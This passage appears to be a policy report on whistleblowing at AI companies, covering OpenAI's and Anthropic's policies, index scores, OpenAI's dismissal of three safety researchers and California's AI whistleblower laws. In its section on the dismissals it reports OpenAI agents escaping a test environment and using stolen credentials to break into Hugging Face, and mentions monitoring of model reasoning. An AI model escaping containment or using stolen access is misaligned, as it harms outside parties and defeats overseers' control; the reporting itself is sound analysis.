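Ruth, the hypothetical contractor whose 18 successful attacks became 4 in a published report, would have to guess which process applied. If she reported that somebody had falsified the figure, OpenAI would probably treat it as misconduct and investigate. If she reported only that the safeguards seemed weaker than the public had been told, that would be a safety concern, and the reviewers might conclude that the proper managers had approved the figure. Ruth does not know whether anyone falsified anything and needs an investigation to find out.

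The new policy is weaker than the old one in two respects. In 2024 OpenAI listed any breach of its safety policies alongside fraud and theft. It now counts such a breach as misconduct only if it is intentional or also breaks the law. An accidental failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing and releasing risky models, would therefore go to the softer review. OpenAI also dropped its ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters, and now explains instead that it cannot see the hotline's metadata. That protects reporters from technical tracing, but a manager could still work out who wrote a report from its contents.

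### How AIWI scored the changes

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (27 January 2026), AIWI called the expanded policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any leading AI company. By AIWI's preliminary count, OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five critical ones: a stronger compliance team, a separate category for safety concerns, and a commitment to keep reporters informed.

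The count is generous, since AIWI itself describes the first two improvements as partial. It gives full credit for the third without mentioning that the deadlines apply to misconduct and not to safety concerns, which matter most to its campaign. Because the total combines full and partial changes, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted most of AIWI's advice or only softened the parts it disliked.

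AIWI says some protections are still missing. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason, and OpenAI does not say that its promise against retaliation binds it beyond what statutes already require. If Ruth sued, the company might also use attorney-client privilege to withhold its lawyers' discussions of her report.

The compliance team's independence is uncertain too. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case. But after an investigation, the investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR and then goes to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". AIWI found no evidence of how independent the team is from executives, HR or the legal department. It also found no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for employees who think the team wrongly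 closed a case.

OpenAI does not commit to publishing results, or even to reporting them regularly to its board. Its policy also omits several procedures that California's SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to people who report certain dangers. AIWI notes that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. However, an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on what the company has told them.

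### Anthropic's partial policy

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under policies it has not released.

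Staff can report anonymously through a platform run by NAVEX, an outside company. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Because this officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, a complaint that Anthropic is breaking the policy may go to the person whose work it criticises. Reports about the officer's behaviour go to the company's president instead. Both are senior executives, so the arrangement would do little to reassure an employee who distrusted the leadership as a whole.

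Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has promised to check that people follow the policy, through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI welcomed this as a first among leading AI companies and said that publishing the results would bring Anthropic to Level 2. Anthropic had already given METR some informal information about use of the channel during a review of the RSP.

Anthropic revised the policy early in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates the latest version to February in one place and to 24 March in another. Anthropic probably revised the policy, which covers breaches of the RSP, to match version 3.0 of the RSP, released on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026).

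This dependence is the policy's main weakness. Anthropic protects employees who report that it has broken the RSP, but it can also rewrite the RSP. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 retreated from an earlier commitment to pause development in certain circumstances. An employee who thought Anthropic should pause might therefore no longer have a breach to report. OpenAI's policy avoids this problem because its category of safety concerns covers any risk of harm, but OpenAI offers only to review those concerns.

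### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In the July 2025 edition of its safety index, before AIWI's launch, the Future of Life Institute had also called on companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI cited the index in support of its own demand.

Three of the four governance indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern whistleblowing. They cover whether a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. A panel of seven outside experts considers this evidence and grades each company's governance as a whole. In July 2026 Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

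The institute measures each policy's quality by scoring 29 features from 0 to 10. The features fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection, investigation, management of the system, and provisions specific to AI. Most come from ISO 37002, the EU's whistleblowing directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce. The institute bases its scores on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and gives a feature zero when it has no information about it.

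The table combines the quality scores with what each of AIWI's six companies had made public by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Company | Public by June 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of the RSP only | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but no whistleblowing policy | 4.9 | 5.6 |
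| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy, but not its whistleblower policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | Not scored | 0.5 |

The scores partly measure how much a company tells the institute. Of five American companies, only Meta did not answer the survey in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It answered in 2026, and its score more than doubled. Meta is writing new rules for reports about AI risks, so some of the rise may reflect a real change, but the extra information probably explains much of it.

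Google has one of the highest scores, although the public cannot read its whistleblowing policy. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies covered whistleblowing, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune that Google's openness about its whistleblower policy was an example of how companies had improved. Google's openness with the institute is useful, but it does not let an employee's lawyer or a journalist check the text. AIWI cites a different evaluation that ranked Google among the bottom three of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands.

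Some individual scores are doubtful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero on whether investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous whistleblower. OpenAI's hotline allows this, and the institute had given it 10 out of 10 for the same feature the previous December. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process in the company's policy.

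The institute also seems to have miscalculated Google's average for the group of AI-specific features, giving it as 9 although Google scored 10 on all four. The published totals appear to be averages of the five group scores. If so, correcting Google's figure would raise its total to about 5.8, the highest of any company, and correcting OpenAI's zero would raise its total to about 5.6. The order of the top three companies therefore means very little. Such errors are far too small to explain the gap between these companies and xAI, but the gap could partly reflect xAI's silence, which forced the institute to rely on the company's 2025 survey answers.

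### Where the companies stand

By June 2026 OpenAI had published a full policy, Anthropic had published one covering a single subject, and the other four companies had not published theirs. None of the six had reached Level 2. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which AIWI does not track, had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute.

AIWI's own rating table is a poor guide to which companies have published their policies. In June 2026 it still marked Anthropic "No" at Level 1, and its entries were identical to those in a copy from August 2025. AIWI could argue that Anthropic's policy is only partial, but it more likely failed to update the table, because in December 2025 it had called Anthropic the second major AI company to publish and counted only four of the six as not having done so. The campaign works by comparing companies, so a company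 that publishes and sees no change in its rating has less reason to do more.

### Why the companies changed

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, nine months before the campaign began. AIWI can therefore claim credit for at most Anthropic's partial policy and some of the changes in OpenAI's revision.

AIWI itself reports that OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when AIWI's findings arrived. This is the main reason to doubt that AIWI influenced the new policy. Companies have an interest in saying this because it makes them look responsible rather than pressured. But the claim is plausible, because SB 53 had taken effect less than two weeks before the date on the new policy. OpenAI refers to the law by name and links to the page where California's attorney general accepts reports.

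A wish to comply with SB 53 would presumably explain the policy's monthly updates, but not a category as broad as any risk of harm. OpenAI also added a possible check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after certain cases close, which AIWI does not list among the law's requirements. These additions fit AIWI's criticisms better. AIWI had objected to the legal team's control of the process, the confusing scope and the lack of feedback to reporters, and OpenAI changed all three.

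Most experts would have made the same criticisms, which follow from well-known standards. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for acknowledging reports within seven days and zero for giving feedback within three months. OpenAI's new policy meets both standards for reports of misconduct. OpenAI could have taken these deadlines from AIWI, the institute's index, the EU's directive or its own lawyers.

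The law probably determined when OpenAI revised its policy, and outside criticism may have influenced some of the details. AIWI does not say when it sent its findings. A draft from before then would show which changes OpenAI had already planned, but the company has not published one.

AIWI has a better claim to have influenced Anthropic, which published its policy less than five months after AIWI's campaign called for publication. SB 53 cannot fully explain this, because the law requires companies to provide an anonymous channel but not to publish their policies. AIWI also calls Anthropic the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but the law was about to take effect and Anthropic had publicly supported it.

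Anthropic also had its own reasons to publish. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had already committed the company to an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, so the campaign did not create the system. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic said it expected to share more "in the near future", which shows that it already had publication in mind. The EU's code of practice for AI developers lists publishing the whistleblowing policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. AIWI and the institute were asking for the same thing at the same time, and their effects cannot be separated using the public record.

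Google, Meta and xAI faced the same campaign, index and Californian law but did not publish their policies. The Information suggested early in 2026 that OpenAI's new policy might put pressure on its rivals, but none of the remaining four had published by June. Outside pressure seems to have worked only on companies that were already fairly willing. OpenAI had published once before, and Anthropic had a policy ready and had backed the law. A campaign may lead such companies to publish some months earlier or improve the text. There is no sign yet that it can get a company to publish a policy it wants to keep private.

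### Why a published policy does not show a working system

AIWI acknowledges that a company with a good policy can still have a bad whistleblowing system. Managers may ignore the policy, investigators may lack time or expertise, staff may not know about it, and colleagues may informally punish someone who reports a concern in ways that no policy catches. AIWI quotes an insider who expected this kind of subtle retaliation.

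The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's policy full marks for listing forbidden forms of retaliation and for protecting people who make honest mistakes, but Sarah Wynn-Williams faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaches the ruling against promoting *Careless People* or disparaging Meta. Her case concerns a contract she signed on leaving, and a policy on internal reports would not necessarily cover it. That distinction may not reassure a current employee deciding whether to trust the hotline. The institute concluded that Meta's enforcement of the agreement undermined the company's reasonable scores.

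Known cases are an imperfect test of a company's culture, however. The institute found no public record of retaliation or disputes over whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That could mean these companies treat critics well, have few critics, or have employees who are afraid to speak. At Google, an employee accused the company of retaliating after she reported a manager, but a tribunal judge dismissed all her claims. Counting accusations would hold dismissed claims like hers against a company, while counting only proven cases would miss everyone who settled or stayed silent.

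Level 2 figures would be better evidence, depending on which ones a company chose. Figures on what happens to the people who report are more informative than the number of reports. Suppose that 20 employees report problems under their own names at a company where a tenth of all staff leave each year, and six of the 20 leave within a year. Ordinary turnover would account for about two of the six. The others might have left in disgust or already been planning to go, so the figure would not prove retaliation, but it would give the board a reason to interview them.

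No AI company publishes such figures. In July 2026 the institute gave all nine companies in its index zero for measuring how well their systems work and for having an independent body certify them. As a standard for a company's culture, it suggests that at least 70 per cent of staff should agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. AIWI offers to find companies an external auditor free of charge. Anthropic, which has already promised monitoring and external reviews, could publish results with the least extra work.

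## Safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, less than nine months after expanding its whistleblowing policy. They say they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's interests, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Much of the dispute concerns conversations with private safety organisations. Neither the policy nor the law clearly protects such conversations.

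### The dismissals

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

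The researchers also worried about whether people could still monitor advanced models, partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. On 1 September, The Information published an article about security concerns over a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's latest model at the time. All three researchers regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before they lost their jobs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026).

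The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the newspaper that three people had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The Journal initially named nobody, then used anonymous sources to identify the three, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that abrupt terminations like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information. They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour its commitment to let outside auditors work inside the company. They also feared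 OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing auditors' access.

Each researcher has also given a separate account of the reason OpenAI gave for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working with executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
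| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

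### What each side has documented

The researchers' evidence is mostly their own testimony. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally, so he may have no document to show. OpenAI has published even less. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it has not said publicly what information was at issue, who received it or which rules the three are accused of breaking. An employer can have good reasons to say little about a dismissal, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, but outsiders then cannot check its account.

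News reports have provided some of the missing details. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) gives the most specific account, in which OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically.

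This detail has plausible innocent explanations. OpenAI had itself given Redwood and METR six days of access after the Hugging Face attack, so some contact with Greenblatt may have been legitimate work. Disappearing messages are also a common precaution among people who discuss sensitive subjects. But OpenAI could reasonably ask why staff would discuss its business on a channel that kept no record. If the messages are gone, both sides have lost their best evidence.

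Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the "way" he communicated with METR, which could mean he used a channel or shared a detail that OpenAI had not authorised. He may have thought his role allowed it. The three say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs", so the disagreement may be about what those mandates covered.

They also deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably mean without permission, since METR could hardly have investigated the attack without seeing anything confidential. Korbak's instructions for working with METR would therefore be useful evidence, but neither side has published them.

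OpenAI faced a similar dispute earlier, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. There too, most of what the public learned about the dismissal came from the dismissed employee. Mowshowitz introduced the details in *OpenAI #8* with the caution "at least according to Leopold".

### What the policy and the law covered

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against employees who report concerns through its own channels, and recognises their right to go to government agencies and Congress. METR and Redwood are neither internal channels nor government bodies. The policy would protect the researchers most clearly if they had raised a safety concern internally and OpenAI had dismissed them for it. None of the three has publicly described using the anonymous hotline or filing a report with the compliance team. Balesni dealt with executives and board members, but he describes this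 as work on an agreement between companies, not as a complaint.

The researchers' main defence, that they were doing their jobs, makes the policy harder to apply. A promise to protect people who report concerns does not obviously cover an employee whose normal duties annoy management. This is a particular problem for safety staff, whose work is largely finding and discussing faults. Unlike an accountant who reports fraud, a safety researcher who tells an evaluator that a model is hard to monitor may be doing routine work.

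Charlie Bullock, whose 2025 article with Arnold described the weakness of existing protections, wrote on X that California law protects whistleblowers who report internally, to the government or to law enforcement. It does not protect disclosures to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes Bullock as saying that he knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that the law probably should not cover them. Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

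Bullock's view is reasonable, because a company could not keep its model designs secret if every employee could share them with any group they trusted. But AI companies increasingly rely on private evaluators for work that a regulator might do in another industry. On 12 September Sam Altman said that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If companies want evaluators to have that much access, they need to tell employees in writing what they may discuss with evaluators. A law could also protect disclosures to evaluators the company has already approved, without protecting disclosures to anyone else.

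If the three complained of retaliation under OpenAI's policy, the compliance team would probably handle the complaint and have to judge a decision that senior people had made or approved. Korbak says that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. AIWI had found no evidence of how independent the compliance team is, and no right of appeal.

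A court or a state labour agency would be more independent, but the researchers would have to bring the claim themselves, and they do not appear to have done so. Some employment contracts instead require disputes to go to a private arbitrator. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this keeps the disputes out of public view. It is unclear whether the researchers' contracts require arbitration.

### Why an outsider cannot settle the question

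An employee who alleges retaliation generally has to show that they did something the law protects, that the employer knew about it, and that it contributed to the dismissal. The employer can argue that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Outsiders do not know enough to decide whether the researchers made a protected report or whether OpenAI would have dismissed them without one.

The timing fits both accounts. OpenAI dismissed the three after weeks of public posts about safety, which is consistent with wanting to silence them. But the dismissals also came a month after The Information's article on Astra, which is consistent with a search for leaks prompted by the article. The date OpenAI opened its investigation and the reason it recorded for doing so would help show which account is right.

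OpenAI's treatment of other employees would be better evidence. If it found ten people who had used disappearing messages with outside experts and dismissed only the three who had spoken publicly about safety, that would strongly suggest it was punishing them for their views. If it dismissed all ten, the messages would be a more likely explanation. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone else for opening an email through access it had forgotten to remove. If Wang's account is accurate, this was a mistake that many companies would treat with a warning.

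The three different reasons are also ambiguous. A thorough investigation could have uncovered separate violations by three colleagues, or managers who wanted to remove three critics could have searched until they found something against each. Even a proven violation would not rule out retaliation, because an employer may dismiss a troublesome employee for a breach it would overlook in a loyal one.

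OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues report that this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

That accusation is unrelated to safety, so the dispute is largely about whether she did it and whether OpenAI would have fired another executive for the same conduct. The October dispute is harder to resolve because the alleged misconduct overlaps with the safety work. Everyone could agree that Balesni often spoke to outside safety groups and still disagree about whether this was part of his job or broke the rules.

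Sayidali and colleagues concede that almost nobody could prove the January dismissal was retaliation. Yet they introduce it, after describing Kokotajlo's case, with "The pattern continues". Koch, one of the three authors, runs AIWI, whose campaign benefits from the case whether or not retaliation occurred. Two disputed dismissals in a year justify an independent inquiry, but they cannot show a pattern of retaliation until someone establishes what happened in at least one of them.

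### The letter from House Democrats

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was already pressing OpenAI about its security. On 10 August he led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. Both companies replied, but Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been open enough. When the Journal reported the dismissals, he wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company another demand.

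He did so on 29 October, in a letter that 20 House Democrats signed. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answer could supply some of the missing comparisons.

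The members also described an earlier failure of internal reporting. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August reply to Casar. Constantin does not identify the two employees, so it is unclear whether they are among the people OpenAI later dismissed.

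These warnings may be more important than the dismissals. The employees used the company's internal channels as intended, telling people with the power to act, but the executives apparently chose speed. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that in a replay of the events, its new monitoring system had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours in advance. Engineers can more easily design a monitor to catch an attack when they know how it unfolded, but the result still suggests that the employees were right and that better monitoring might have prevented serious harm.

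There is no sign that the letter changed how OpenAI treats whistleblowers. The company does not appear to have published answers, reinstated the researchers or revised its whistleblowing policy. The letter cannot have caused OpenAI's pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, because the members were asking the company to keep that pause in place. Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer a letter. California's attorney general has stronger powers and subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, but according to Nolan that investigation concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks. It might uncover how managers responded to warnings without examining why the three researchers lost their jobs.

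### What support organisations did

The clearest public response from support organisations was *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune on 12 October that Karl Koch of AIWI and Amber Scorah of Psst wrote with Alex Turner. They argued that a voluntary system lets an AI company share only what it wants, and that OpenAI had policed its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. As evidence, they listed several attacks by OpenAI's agents that the company had been slow to disclose, including at least one that it did not disclose for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

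The article makes a strong case against relying on voluntary disclosure, whoever is right about the dismissals. It is less careful when it argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators but dismissed people for allegedly doing so. A company can promise evaluators access and still object if an employee gives them information the promise didn't cover. The article would have been more persuasive if it had asked OpenAI to publish the rules that Korbak and his colleagues supposedly broke.

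The article probably did not prompt the letter from Congress, because Casar had promised the letter 11 days before the article appeared. The article may have helped him recruit other signatories, though there is no direct evidence of this. There is also no public record that a support organisation advised the researchers, found them a lawyer or paid their costs, but such help is normally confidential. It would have been natural for the three researchers to seek legal advice on their letter and coordinated posts, but they could also have written them without help.

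Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and the reporting that followed, may have helped the researchers more. They criticised OpenAI publicly about a week after losing their jobs. Under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, they might have had to give up either the letter or most of their savings. Their own exit terms are not public, so how much the change affected them is unknown.

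The case also suggests that the usual advice to whistleblowers may not suit every situation. Support organisations encourage insiders to use encrypted messages on their own devices, and Frances Haugen first spoke to her lawyer on Signal. This makes sense for a private conversation with a lawyer, but an employee who talks to outside evaluators as part of the job may be safer with a company channel and written permission, because they leave a record the employee can later rely on. A lawyer could also explain whether an employee has to let the company search a personal phone, which is much more useful to know before an investigation than after it.

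### Jacob Coxon and the word "whistleblower"

On 5 October, when the three researchers had not yet commented publicly on their dismissals, Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, told a New York City Council hearing that AI companies "are being extremely reckless given the stakes". AFP called him a whistleblower in the headline of its report, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). CBS News linked to a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower", evidently Coxon, who had repeated a warning about AI in testimony.

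Coxon's testimony was a public warning by a former insider. AFP's summary mentions no secret document, no specific violation and no retaliation by Anthropic. He spoke to elected officials, which fits a broad definition of whistleblowing, though a city council has little power over how companies train AI models. According to AFP, several leading figures in AI later voiced similar concerns. They may have been responding to him, or to the same events that alarmed him.

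Journalists and politicians called the OpenAI researchers whistleblowers before anyone outside knew what they had done. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Casar in its headline, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), on the day the story broke. Four weeks later the House Democrats still wrote of "apparent whistleblowers". The label does not fit well with the researchers' own account, because they deny making any unauthorised disclosure before they lost their jobs. They became whistleblowers more clearly on 8 October, when they wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies to report that their dismissals were frightening former colleagues into silence.

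The press now uses "whistleblower" for an anonymous source who leaks a document, an employee who objects inside the company, and a former employee who gives an opinion at a public hearing. The source needs secrecy, and the employee needs protection from dismissal. Coxon had already left Anthropic, so he mainly needed to know what his confidentiality agreement allowed him to say. A rise in "whistleblowers" in the news could therefore mean that more people are revealing hidden dangers, or only that more former employees are speaking in public.

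## Whistleblower protection in state AI laws

Whistleblower laws need an exact definition of a whistleblower because it determines who can sue an employer for retaliation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's first attempt at such a definition for AI, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 protects some employees who warn of an AI catastrophe even if their company has broken no law, but Wiener's earlier drafts protected many more people.

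### SB 1047 before and after the Right to Warn letter

SB 1047 had whistleblower terms from its first draft. The version Wiener introduced on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have forbidden developers of the largest models to stop employees from telling California's Attorney General that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules, or to punish employees who did. The Right to Warn letter appeared almost four months later, so it cannot have prompted these terms. But the terms covered only breaches of the bill, a weakness the letter's signatories soon criticised in existing law.

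The letter probably helped to widen the bill's whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing two weeks after the letter, opens with three paragraphs from it and records Wiener's commitment to expand the protections. The committee used those paragraphs, which concern the dangers of AI and the weakness of corporate governance, to support the bill as a whole. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that she had helped to add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Vox had exposed OpenAI's agreements before the letter, so the press deserves part of the credit here too.

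A late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* addressed the signatories' main complaint by also letting employees report that a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", whether or not the company had broken a rule. Employees could go to the state's Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General, and the ban on silencing staff extended to the developer's contractors and subcontractors. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel, according to *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, a summary by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

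Daniel Kokotajlo supported the bill partly because of these terms. He told reporters that if it had been in force in 2022, it would have prevented Microsoft's unapproved test of an early GPT-4 in India, or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because the committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used only about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them, and GPT-4 was older than those models.

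Technology companies fought SB 1047 hard but said little about its whistleblower terms. The Markup noted that even the long letters Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers gave these terms little attention and concentrated on testing requirements and other safety rules. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size instead of by how people use them. The whistleblower terms therefore seem to have failed because of other parts of the bill.

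### The expert report and the first drafts of SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its report in June 2025. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) quotes the report's main passage on whistleblowers. Like the Right to Warn signatories, the experts observed that many existing protections focus on violations of law. They wrote that policymakers "may consider" covering a broader range of activities. According to San Francisco Public Press, they also favoured protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

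Wiener put whistleblower protections in SB 53 before the experts' report came out. In March 2025 the bill contained only those protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The state Senate passed it 37–0 in May. In July, after the report, Wiener added rules on safety plans, public reports and dangerous incidents.

The July draft allowed any employee of a large developer to report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the bill. It also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside evaluators or their employees from taking the same concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. At first, a risk counted as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Bennett records that the committee lowered the casualty threshold to 50, which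 made more warnings reportable.

### The amendments of September 2025

Amendments made to the bill between 2 and 5 September limited protection for reports of catastrophic risk to "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They also removed all protection for contractors and outside evaluators. The table compares the main versions.

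| Text | Who is protected | For reporting what | To whom | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Employees | Breaches of the bill's safety rules | Attorney General | Civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost |
| SB 1047, late version | Employees, including those of contractors and subcontractors | Breaches, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Court orders, and a civil action by the Attorney General |
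| SB 53, July 2025 | Employees; outside evaluators, against contracts that silence them | Breaches, or a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer | Court orders and legal fees; civil penalty with no amount yet |
| SB 53 as law, safety staff | Covered employees | Breaches, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees; $10,000 fine under older labour law |
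| SB 53 as law, other staff | All other employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Lawsuit and $10,000 fine under older labour law |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, says that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include removing contractors, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list does not mention the new restriction to safety staff. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 votes to 8. Legislators and campaigners therefore had about a week to study the new text.

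### Who asked for what

The Signals Network had supported an early draft. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still listed it as a supporter on 9 September, four days after the amendments. Margaux Ewen, who directs its protection programme, later said the network "finds it concerning" that the bill had narrowed who could be a protected whistleblower. Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group on the same list, was also disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg, its advocacy director, said supporters had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. The Assembly committee had warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Being listed as a supporter is therefore weak evidence that a group got what it wanted or had read the final text.

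Only one of the seven support organisations described at the start, The Signals Network, appears on the Senate's list. AIWI, Psst and the others may have advised legislators privately. The bill's official sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, none of which mainly supports whistleblowers.

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, defended narrowing who the law covered. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's office about trade secrets and bad publicity. He argued that if the law covered too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. He described the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting the companies' secrets.

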